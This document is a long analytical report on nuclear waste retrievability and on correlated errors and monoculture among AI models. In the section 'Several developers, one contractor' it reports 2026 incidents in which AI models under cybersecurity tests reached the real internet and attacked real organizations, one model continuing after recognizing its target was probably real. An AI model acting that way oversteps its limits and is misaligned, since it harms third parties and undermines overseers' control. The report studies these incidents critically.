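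Stocamine is a better comparison for Cigéo than Asse, which was not designed for retrieval, because Stocamine came with a legal promise of reversibility, though it holds toxic rather than radioactive waste. In 1997 the French authorities gave the operator a 30-year permit to store industrial waste in a potash mine at Wittelsheim, in Alsace, on the understanding that the waste could be removed. The site took in about 44,000 tonnes, including waste containing arsenic, cyanide and mercury. In September 2002 a fire broke out underground and burned for about two months, ending deliveries after less than four years.

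Retrieval did not begin until 2014. By then the salt had been closing in on the galleries for over a decade, and parts of the roof had fallen. Workers removed about 2,300 tonnes by 2017, or 5 per cent of the total, but their selection included about 95 per cent of the mercury. The state then decided that removing the rest would be too dangerous. By that time Parliament had changed the rule in the 1991 act, so that operators could store products indefinitely at a site that had taken no deliveries for at least a year. The prefect authorized permanent storage in 2023, and in February 2024 the Conseil d'État let the sealing work proceed.

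So the operator broke both the technical promise and the legal one. Residents who accepted a temporary store now have a permanent one beneath one of Europe's largest aquifers. The case is especially awkward for Cigéo's defenders because the 1991 act that contained the original duty to remove dangerous products also contained the research programme that led to Cigéo. But Stocamine lacked much of what the 2016 act requires, including a pilot phase, retrieval tests and regular reviews of reversibility.

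The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in a salt bed in New Mexico, is the only deep repository in the United States that takes radioactive waste. About 650 metres underground, it holds plutonium-contaminated material from weapons work. On 14 February 2014 a drum burst there, nine days after a truck fire in another part of the mine. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed the drum with nitrate salts and an organic cat litter, and the mixture heated up. Filters caught most of the radioactive material, but a little reached the surface and more than twenty workers received small doses.

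The Department of Energy put no waste underground for almost three years. Its first recovery plan budgeted $242 million, excluding a new ventilation system, and the *Los Angeles Times* later estimated the long-term cost at around $2 billion. More than 300 similar drums were already in the repository. The department sealed the rooms that contained them rather than retrieving them, because that was quicker and exposed fewer people than handling drums that might also burst.

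Federal rules had required a site where most of the waste could still be removed for a reasonable time. The department never used this option, but it did stop deliveries and change how laboratories packed their drums. The accident also shows the limits of a pilot phase. One drum burst among more than 150,000 containers, so a random sample of 6,000 would have had less than a 4 per cent chance of including it.

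At all three sites, the problem that gave people a reason to remove waste also made removing it harder. Brine threatens Asse's workers as well as its waste, the fire at Stocamine delayed retrieval while the galleries closed, and the contents of the drums in New Mexico made them risky to handle. This is a common-cause failure of disposal and retrieval, and a legal duty to preserve access does little to prevent it. Three troubled sites can't show how often retrieval would fail at a well-chosen one, but they suggest that planners should not treat failures of disposal and retrieval as independent.

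### Freedom and burdens for later generations

Defenders of reversibility usually argue from consent. People born in 2100 will live with a repository that nobody asked them about, so they should be able to change it. The French government used this argument in reply to a question in the Assemblée nationale, saying that the 2016 definition preserves future generations' ability to revise earlier choices.

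An open repository also requires those people to maintain its tunnels, train staff and keep enough money and public order to close it one day. CoRWM judged that leaving the waste in other forms of storage was riskier than disposal, so it recommended moving to disposal as soon as practicable, as long as the public remained confident. A fund can pay later generations for the work, but it cannot guarantee that they will be able to do it. If war, bankruptcy or neglect has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of interrupting care of the site, the chance of an interruption within a century is 39 per cent.

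This is a strong argument against keeping a repository open indefinitely, but a weaker one against keeping it open while the country is still filling it, since people have to be there anyway. French reactors will go on producing waste for decades, so much of Cigéo's hundred years of reversibility should coincide with ordinary operation.

The other main argument for reversibility is that it protects against faults nobody has thought of, though how well depends on when they appear. The barriers should last for thousands of years, and keeping the tunnels open for a century will not help if a container starts to leak after 3,000. Reversibility protects much better against faults in handling, packing and mining, which tend to appear within decades. It also helps if new research shows long in advance that a barrier will fail.

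The choice of when to close can be put as a comparison for each further year. Suppose $b$ is the chance that people will discover a serious fault in the buried waste that year, $s$ is the chance that retrieval will still work, and $B$ is what they would save by retrieving it through open tunnels rather than dealing with it after closure. Keeping the site open costs $m$ and carries a chance $a$ of an accident that costs $A$. Another year is worthwhile if

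$$b\,s\,B > m + a\,A$$

If $b$ is 0.1 per cent, $s$ is a half and $B$ is €40 billion, the year is worth €20 million before any costs. If three out of four faults also block retrieval, as experience in salt mines suggests they might, it is worth €10 million. Nobody knows $b$, but it should fall as the years pass without bad news, while $m$ and $a$ will probably rise as the tunnels age. The option to retrieve therefore has value, but usually not enough to justify keeping it in its cheapest form for ever.

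Flooding is one of the accidents in $a$. An open shaft can let water in, and salt mines are particularly vulnerable because water dissolves the salt. Dense clay and good granite let in much less water. An operator can also seal each zone once it is full, which moves the waste there to stage 4 of the NEA's scale and leaves only the newest sections exposed. Sealing by zones makes the waste somewhat harder to retrieve, but the operator doesn't have to choose between keeping the whole site open and closing all of it.

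Longer operation also means that workers spend more years underground near radioactive material, and retrieval would expose people again. The NEA stresses that the retrieved waste would need new facilities and that regulators would have to justify the doses, as they did for emplacement. Time reduces some of this danger. Caesium-137 and strontium-90, which account for much of the radiation from high-level waste in its first centuries, have half-lives of about 30 years, so about a tenth of each remains after 100 years. Retrieving sound packages could be safer in 2180 than in 2090, though the packages are less likely to be sound by then.

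The same decay creates a security problem. Spent fuel contains plutonium, and its radiation is intense enough to discourage theft for only the first century or so. If owners can reach the fuel easily, a later government or an armed group may also be able to. This objection is strongest in countries that bury spent fuel whole, such as Finland and Sweden. It applies less to the high-level waste intended for Cigéo, most of which comes from reprocessing plants that have already removed nearly all the plutonium. Fuel in a surface store is easier to take than fuel in an open repository, so retrievability is a security risk mainly when compared with prompt closure.

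Critics also suspect that reversibility is offered to win consent. The history partly supports them, since French politicians took up the idea after protests had stopped Andra's work. The energy analyst Laponche (2024), in *CIGEO REVERSIBILITÉ ET RÉCUPÉRABILITÉ*, traces the condition back further, to an official commission in the early 1980s. He describes it as the possibility for future generations to reverse the choice of deep disposal and so recover the waste. That is a larger promise than retrieval on terms consistent with a closure strategy, so residents who hear it would have a fair complaint if they got only the more limited retrieval.

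Winning consent is an acceptable purpose if people know what they are agreeing to. The NEA found that public pressure was often less about easy retrieval than about avoiding irreversible steps and keeping a say in later decisions. It also insists that organizations tell people how flexibility declines over time. The almost even split in the French inquiry suggests that the law has not settled the argument, although people with strong views are the most likely to contribute.

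### Technical ability and procedure

French law mostly guarantees procedures (reviews, plans and votes). Its firmest technical requirements apply only during the pilot phase. After that, the ability to retrieve the waste depends on the condition of the linings, the closure strategy and money that nobody has set aside. Germany's 500-year rule is more technical because it sets how long containers must last, but it creates no fund or organization to recover them.

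The procedural part may still be the more valuable, because it can keep further waste out of a faulty repository. If a country fills a repository evenly over 100 years and finds a fault after 40, stopping keeps out 60 per cent of the waste, even if no one can retrieve the rest. Stopping doesn't require robots or put miners at risk, but the remaining waste needs safe storage elsewhere. The inquiry commission also recommended that France continue work on long-term storage, which would give a future Parliament somewhere to put the waste if it voted to stop.

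## Correlated errors among AI models

A hospital that relies on one AI model can keep a second from another developer as a backup, just as a grid operator can buy inverters from several manufacturers. The backup is useful only if it works when the first model fails. In an experiment by Ron and colleagues, programs written by different language models often failed on the same inputs, which gives some reason to doubt that the backup would work. But the experiment covered only one programming task, and a more general answer depends on what the models have in common and how often they make the same mistakes across many tasks.

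### What the models have in common

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and developers first train them to predict the next piece of a text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to write and test software, points out that developers also draw on overlapping public text collections, adapt common base models and use the same tests. Nobody outside the companies can say how much the training data overlaps, because the leading developers publish little about it.

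*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) compared how often specially trained versions of GPT-4o and Llama corrected each of 54 types of error, and found a rank correlation of 0.947. It attributes the similar mistakes to shared architecture, training objective and web text. But the two models had all three in common, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered, or whether some types of error are just hard to correct.

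After initial training, developers adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests that this may give different models similar habits, including how confident they sound, but does not test the idea. Some developers also train on other models' answers, which can pass on those models' mistakes. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had done this with OpenAI's models. Companies rarely admit to the practice, so its extent is unclear.

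The models also depend on much of the same equipment. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use. Google designs its own and rents them to Anthropic, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both kinds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud services. In June 2025 Google Cloud copied a record with blank fields to all its regions within seconds, crashing software in each one, according to the incident report quoted on programmer Simon Willison's weblog. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, interrupted access to both ChatGPT and Claude. Outages like these can make a model and its backup unavailable at the same time, though they don't make two models give the same wrong answer.

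Developers also hire some of the same outside firms to test their models. One of them, Irregular, has worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In 2026 all three reported that an error in Irregular's test environments had let their models reach the internet.

### The component-sharing hypothesis

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes a common worry that when organizations all use the same algorithm, it may improve their decisions in normal conditions but do much worse after an unexpected shock. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to different systems that share components. Its "component-sharing hypothesis" is that such systems will fail the same people more often.

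They measured this by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 10 per cent of applicants. If their mistakes were independent, all three would wrongly reject the same 0.1 per cent of applicants. If the real figure is 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 5.

In their first experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of models to predict facts about people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. In some sets, all the models learned from records of the same people, while in others, each model learned from a separate sample of the same population. The two kinds of set were about equally accurate, but the models trained on the same people usually failed together more often.

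Sharing a base model did not always make models fail together more often. In a test on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed together more often than models built on CLIP, a system that links images and text. The researchers had expected the opposite. The result arose perhaps because the models trained from scratch had learned only from celebrity photographs and picked up the quirks of that collection. In a test on text, models that kept every parameter of a shared base model failed together most. But models that kept 99.92 per cent of the parameters failed together about as often as models in which training had changed all of them. Shared components can therefore cause joint failures, but counting those components is a poor way to estimate the number of failures.

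### Counting shared wrong answers

A more direct approach is to give two models the same questions and look at those they both get wrong:

$$A = \frac{\text{questions on which both give the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions on which both are wrong}}$$

$A$ leaves out correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. If two models pick at random among the three wrong answers to a four-choice question, they agree with probability $3 \times (\tfrac{1}{3})^2$, or one time in three. So if both are wrong on 150 questions, about 50 identical answers would be expected by chance. If they give 90, $A$ is 60 per cent.

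*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for every pair of models on two public leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Both use multiple-choice exam questions, but most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options rather than four.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
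| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs that agree more than chance predicts | 97.5% | 100% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +2 points | +7 points |
| Effect of having the same base architecture | – | +8 points |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +14 points | +5 points |

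On HELM, having different developers reduced the agreement between models only slightly, so a customer would gain little diversity by buying a second model from another company. Some pairs from different companies were almost identical. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, which were about 22 per cent of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Such a close match is hard to explain unless one model derives from the other or both derive from a third.

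The most worrying result is that more accurate models made more similar errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues reported the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. The two papers are not fully independent, since both used data from the Hugging Face leaderboard.

Errors in the tests may explain part of the trend. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6 per cent of the questions in MMLU, the set that HELM uses, contain errors. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are marked as making the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. But wrong keys cannot be the whole explanation, because *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports a trend in the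 same direction for choices that have no correct answer.

Shared errors also make models less reliable as judges of one another. Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others using its own answers as the key. It overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their answers correct when they repeated its mistakes.

Correlated errors also limit the value of voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per cent of questions the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given. A user who did not know in advance which model was best might still prefer the vote to a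 model chosen at random.

### Estimates and forecasts

When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how closely the errors of different models move together. If $n$ answers are equally reliable and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent answers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more answers could not raise this above 1.7. Models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than models from different families.

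Spiro studied forecasts instead, and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes were already known, but the prompt didn't include them. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised it slightly. Spiro concludes that the models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

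That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation builds in much of the correlation. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome is therefore part of both models' errors. Suppose two people who know nothing about the questions guess independently around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the events happen, the correlation between their errors is

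$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.04} = 0.86$$

although they have no bias in common. The stronger evidence is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters. For 179 questions open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecast before that date with its forecast from February 2023 or later. The community's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20), but they also moved towards the truth. After adjusting for that, Spiro found no significant effect of the models.

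This is weak evidence that the biases did not spread. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than any of the models, so they had little reason to copy the models. Nobody could have consulted GPT-4o in early 2023, more than a year before its release, so the test works only if the models available then had similar biases.

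Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters already overestimated and underestimated much the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. With so few topics, this is only a plausible guess, but if it is right, a person and a model could share a mistake without either having consulted the other.

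### Predicting which models fail together

Since the developer's name is a poor guide, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to identify similar models from their ordinary writing. They collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then used a compression program to compare them. If $C(x)$ is the size of text $x$ after compression, the distance between two texts is

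$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

If each text compresses to 100 bytes and the two together to 150, the distance is 0.5. Texts with many patterns in common compress well together, so the distance between them is small. The researchers repeated the calculation with the bytes of each text in random order, and subtracted the part of the distance that the shuffled texts could explain. The remainder reflected how the models arranged their text, rather than which characters they used.

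They then gave the models ten sets of questions with definite answers. For each pair, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of cases where at least one was wrong. They estimated chance agreement from how the other 36 models had answered the same question. This is a better baseline than one in three, since some wrong options draw more answers than others. If three wrong options attract 70, 20 and 10 per cent of mistaken answers, two independent models will agree 54 per cent of the time, not far below the 60 per cent on HELM.

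Pairs of models whose writing differed more tended to make fewer of the same mistakes, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy and the similarity in meaning of their answers. The average rank correlation was −0.22, and it was negative on all ten sets of questions. Similarity in meaning did not predict shared mistakes on its own, which suggests that two models can say different things and still have the same weaknesses.

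The relationship is modest, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation left after those adjustments. It also depends heavily on the correction for scrambled text, without which greater distance was associated with slightly more shared failure. The main analysis does not adjust for whether models have the same developer, so the measure may partly reflect similarities between related models. Tieman and Markou have not shown that a group of models chosen in this way would be more reliable.

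### Hard questions or similar models

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a more basic objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Claiming that models agree too much requires a baseline for how much they should agree, and the paper shows that a small change in this baseline can make most of the excess agreement disappear. Nikhil Garg also co-authored the study that the paper reanalyses most closely.

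Their baseline allows for the fact that some questions are harder than others, the same fact that explains joint failures in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. It gives model $j$ this chance of being right on question $i$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\Phi$ turns the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues fitted this formula to each answer option and checked whether the models' remaining errors were still correlated. With $d_i$ fixed at zero, the HELM models seemed strongly correlated. When $d_i$ could vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

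The result also depends on which models are in the sample. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, which one would expect to be similar, the method showed almost no correlation between them. Correlation appeared as they added models from other developers. If every model in a sample gets a question wrong, the method treats the question as hard, and only adding a model that gets it right would change that. A finding of no monoculture could therefore mean that the models are independent or that they are all alike.

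More data of the same kind would not settle the matter. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independent behaviour, so the analyst must decide on other grounds what the baseline should explain. They cannot say whether the HELM models form a monoculture. On the larger and more varied Hugging Face leaderboard, the models fell into two clusters that matched their origins better than their accuracy or strengths in different subjects, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there.

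Given these results, the excess of 60 per cent over one in three in the earlier studies does not measure how much weakness models share. The 60 per cent figure describes particular models on particular questions. Comparisons between pairs of models are more reliable because all the pairs answered the same questions, so the effect of developer is better supported than the overall excess. The effect of accuracy is less certain because strong models make most of their errors on hard questions.

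The reason two models fail together makes no immediate difference to someone buying a backup, though. If each model fails on half of the hard questions and none of the others, like the programs in the example of Eckhardt and Lee's theory, adjusting for difficulty leaves no excess correlation, but the backup still fails in half the cases where the first model fails.

The reason models make the same errors matters when deciding what to buy next. If the questions they get wrong are hard for any system, a third model won't help much. If those questions are hard only for transformers that have learned from web text, a different kind of system or a human expert might get them right. Testing only such transformers cannot show which is true.

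### Several developers, one contractor

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, which involved six runs and three models (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The models were instructed to break into simulated systems and told they had no internet access, but an error involving Irregular had left a connection open, and they attacked real organizations. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, all built by the same outside partner (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

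Meta reported a similar incident in August. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). OpenAI also reported that an error in Irregular's tests had connected its models to the internet. In one of these tests, the made-up target had the same name as a real website (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's most serious incident began with a similar coincidence.

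It would be easy to conclude that models from all three developers have the same dangerous flaw. But a shared test fault can produce this pattern even if the models have nothing in common. Let $f$ be the chance that a test environment is wrongly connected, and let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that two models then attack a real system, independently of each other. The chance that both do so is

$$\text{one contractor: } f\,a\,b \qquad\qquad \text{separate contractors: } (f\,a)(f\,b)$$

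If $f$ is 1 per cent and $a$ and $b$ are both 50 per cent, sharing a contractor makes a joint incident 100 times as likely. Finding a shared model fault would require running different models in the same environment and comparing what they did.

The Anthropic cases allow a rough comparison of that kind. According to Hamit, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was probably real and continued the attack, while an unreleased research model reached the same conclusion and stopped. Two models from one developer therefore behaved differently under the same test fault. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. The company has an obvious interest in describing them that way, and a wrongly connected test does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued.

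A proper comparison would also require the number of runs that had a live connection and caused no harm, which Irregular has not supplied. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that the company declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* adds that the company's later account gave no total for the incidents.

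Other disclosures that summer had different causes. EDRM (2026), a legal technology organization, republished an article arguing that people who read them as one repeated failure "get the story wrong". In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models found and exploited an unknown vulnerability during the company's own tests. We learn much more about the models from this than from a connection left open by mistake. A model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI acted outside the limits of its test because an allowlist permitted too much. In one set of tests that OpenAI described, the UK government's AI Security Institute had allowed internet access on purpose.

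Many of these tests also ran with reduced safeguards. Anthropic left out the monitoring and filters that it uses for its public models, and the Institute switched off OpenAI's. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often the public versions would fail together.

### From known questions to unknown failures

The studies of agreement all use questions that somebody thought of asking, but a failure nobody has foreseen will probably involve something else. Tieman and Markou come closest to testing whether similarity carries over from one kind of task to another. They found that it does, but weakly, and even their ten sets consisted of questions with known answers.

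Agreement can also change with the instructions. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs of models gave matching answers 53 per cent of the time when the task rewarded them for matching, compared with 31 per cent for people. When the task rewarded them for differing, nearly every pair agreed less often than it did without either reward. An agreement score from one setting may therefore not apply in another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring again after each model update.

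High agreement on known questions is still a useful warning. If two models make many of the same mistakes on law, arithmetic and forecasting, they probably share unknown weaknesses too. Low agreement is much weaker evidence that they share none. Suppose one input in 10,000 is of a kind that every transformer gets wrong. Even if HELM's 14,042 questions were a random sample of what users ask, they would include only one or two such inputs on average, and there would be a 25 per cent chance that they included none. Either way, this shared weakness would barely change the measured agreement.

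Some shared weaknesses lie outside the models, such as in a contractor that several developers use. Comparing Anthropic's answers with Meta's could not have revealed the fault in Irregular's tests, but a list of each developer's contractors would at least have shown that one mistake could affect both.

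## Whether diversifying AI would reduce the danger

An organization that knows where two AI models might fail together can try to avoid the overlap, but this often means accepting a more expensive or less accurate model. Few organizations have much reason to do so, since part of the benefit goes to others. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show that firms can all end up worse off when each chooses the best algorithm available, even if nothing unexpected happens.

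### A shared algorithm in a hiring market

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own private assessment or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm and, to keep the arithmetic simple, every ranking is either right or exactly backwards. Each firm's private assessment is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other firm's, and the algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time. The table shows what a firm gets on average.

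| | Other firm uses its own assessment | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own assessment | 5.13 | 4.82 |
| Algorithm | 5.82 | 5.00 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt it and get 5.00 each, although they would have got 5.13 each by relying on their own assessments. They both miss the best candidate 20 per cent of the time when they use the algorithm, compared with only 9 per cent when each uses its own assessment. The best combination is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its own assessment, but neither wants to be the one using its own assessment, because that firm gets 4.82.

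The loss is small and occurs only within a narrow range. Both firms would gain from sharing the algorithm if it were right more than about 83 per cent of the time, and they would not both adopt it if it were right less than about 78 per cent of the time. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one, sharing the algorithm lowers the total value of the hires by about 4 per cent, and in another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also describe a standard model of ranking in which sharing does no harm.

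Later papers are fairly reassuring about such markets. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms respond strategically to a shared algorithm instead of following its recommendations. But these papers study hiring quality when the algorithm works as expected, so they provide little evidence about hidden faults.

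### The case against monoculture, tested

Raghavan has since examined the wider case against monoculture with the philosopher Brian Hedden. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), they conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

The most prominent objection is that a shared algorithm may be unfair to individuals. If every employer uses it, a person it rates badly may be unable to find work anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is roughly fixed, so about the same number of people will go without one whether employers share an algorithm or use different ones. With three candidates and two jobs, each candidate misses out in two of the six possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings. If all rankings are equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out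 either way. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when only one algorithm produces the rankings.

This reply depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, separate algorithms would leave fewer people without work. A hidden fault could create a similar situation in lending. If all of a country's banks used one model to assess borrowers, and an unforeseen change in the economy made it score everyone too low, the banks would lend less in total rather than lend the same amount to different people.

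Another objection is that a single algorithm gives applicants a single target to manipulate. Hedden and Raghavan point out that applicants can also manipulate an individual firm's algorithm when firms use different ones, and that a shared score that averages several measures is harder to manipulate. This objection too is mainly about individuals, but a similar problem arises in security, where an input that deceives one widely used model could deceive every organization that relies on it.

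Hedden and Raghavan take the objections about information more seriously. Several algorithms that make different errors together contain more information than one. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared one algorithm of the same quality. But firms did slightly better still when they shared an "ensemble" that averaged all the separate scores.

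An ensemble gives only partial protection against unknown failures. If one model makes an odd error, the others can outvote it, but a bad update to the combined product could affect every user at once. Somebody also has to keep paying for the separate models, which Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge may be impractical.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it discourages discovery. If people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record, they may never return to the better option if it happens to do badly early on. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups that learn only from their own results identify the better option more often than one group that shares all its results. They also note that most large online platforms experiment deliberately, and that people with different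 tastes may try neglected options anyway.

This argument comes closest to addressing ignorance, because it concerns things nobody has learned yet. Like Cowan's model of an authority that gives up on a good technology too early, it supports continuing to study several approaches to AI, but it does not show that using several approaches would limit the damage from a hidden fault.

Hedden and Raghavan mention crop failure at the start of their paper and reasonably say that a quick analogy with farming proves little. But they do not test the objection that everything might fail at once, so their conclusion does not rule out that danger. They also leave medicine and criminal justice, where there is no fixed number of places to fill, for later work.

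### Splitting the training data

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study whether a developer with only one set of data can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case.

One way to diversify AI is to split the training data in half and train a separate model on each part. Suppose a model trained on all the data is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and a model trained on half is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If two organizations use the full model, they are both wrong 1 per cent of the time. If they use models from separate halves and every case is equally hard, they are both wrong 0.04 per cent of the time.

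But cases are seldom equally hard. If all the errors come from 4 per cent of cases, and each of the weaker models has an even chance of failing on those, both are wrong in 1 per cent of all cases and splitting gains nothing. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in software.

Cohen and colleagues draw on an earlier mathematical result to show when splitting does help. Let $n$ be the number of examples in each half, and let $d$ measure how complex the rules are that the models can learn. Ignoring constant factors, the worst-case rates are

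$$\text{one model fails: } \frac{d}{n}\ln\frac{n}{d} \qquad\qquad \text{two models fail together: } \frac{d}{n}$$

If $n$ is 1,000 times $d$, the ratio between them is about 7. The result assumes that at least one of the rules the models can learn is exactly right. If none is, both models may fail on the same cases because neither can represent the correct answer.

No training method can make up for information missing from the data. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that repays reliably but looks risky by the usual signs. As with defective packages in Cigéo's pilot phase, a sample can easily miss something this rare. The chance that nobody from the group appears in the data is 37 per cent with 1,000 people chosen at random, 5 per cent with 3,000 and 0.7 per cent with 5,000. If the group is missing, nothing in the data shows that these applicants are different, so every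 model will probably reject them. Splitting the data does not help, because the group is then missing from both halves. Retraining with different random settings does not help either, although it can reduce errors caused by randomness in training. Cohen and colleagues prove that in such cases only more data can make it rarer for all the models to fail together, and they warn that several models give false security unless their data come from independent sources.

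Even independent data sources may not be enough to protect against an unforeseen failure. An event that has never happened is missing from every record of the past, however large, so two developers who shared no data could both be unprepared for it.

### Small models that learn from one another

Diversity could also protect against a slower failure called knowledge collapse. Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models, which may gradually narrow the range of knowledge they contain. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether having more models would slow this process.

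Researchers divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training, the models wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the models for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

A single model did best at first because it had the most data to learn from. Judged by average performance to date, it lost its lead within three or four rounds, and a group of four did best over all ten. With models almost three times as large, a group of sixteen did best. Replacing a tenth of the artificial text with real text narrowed the differences but hardly changed the best number of models.

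The experiment differs greatly from current AI development in model size and training data. Its main models had about 125 million parameters and its largest about 355 million, while Hodel and West think leading systems probably have trillions. The benefit of diversity grew with size, but tests at two small sizes cannot show that this continues in systems thousands of times larger. In the main experiment, the models trained only on artificial text after the first round, whereas developers can filter such text and keep adding human writing.

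The effect of diversity is also hard to separate from the effect of less training. Each model in a group of sixteen was trained on only a sixteenth of the text, and Hodel and West argue that less training is better once the text has become poor. A developer could get that benefit by giving a single model less training. Their further tests suggest that reduced training is not the whole explanation. However, the experiment measured average performance, so it does not show how often diverse models would fail together.

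### Suppliers, models and basic approaches

An organization can diversify its AI in several ways, each of which protects against different failures.

| | What differs | What this can protect against | What may still be shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Companies, contracts and data centres | Bankruptcy, outages or a withdrawn service | The model, if both suppliers adapted the same one |
| Models | Training runs and data | Faults peculiar to one model | Weaknesses of transformers trained on web text |
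| Basic approaches | How systems learn, what they aim at and how people check them | Faults in a whole method | Chips, contractors and mistaken ideas about safety |

Changing suppliers is the easiest of these, but it does the least about faults in the models. Hodel and West want governments to monitor how similar models are, subsidize specialized systems that use less common data, and require developers to disclose more about how they train models. They don't say how much this would cost. Their proposals would mainly diversify models, since a specialized model can still be a transformer trained in the usual way.

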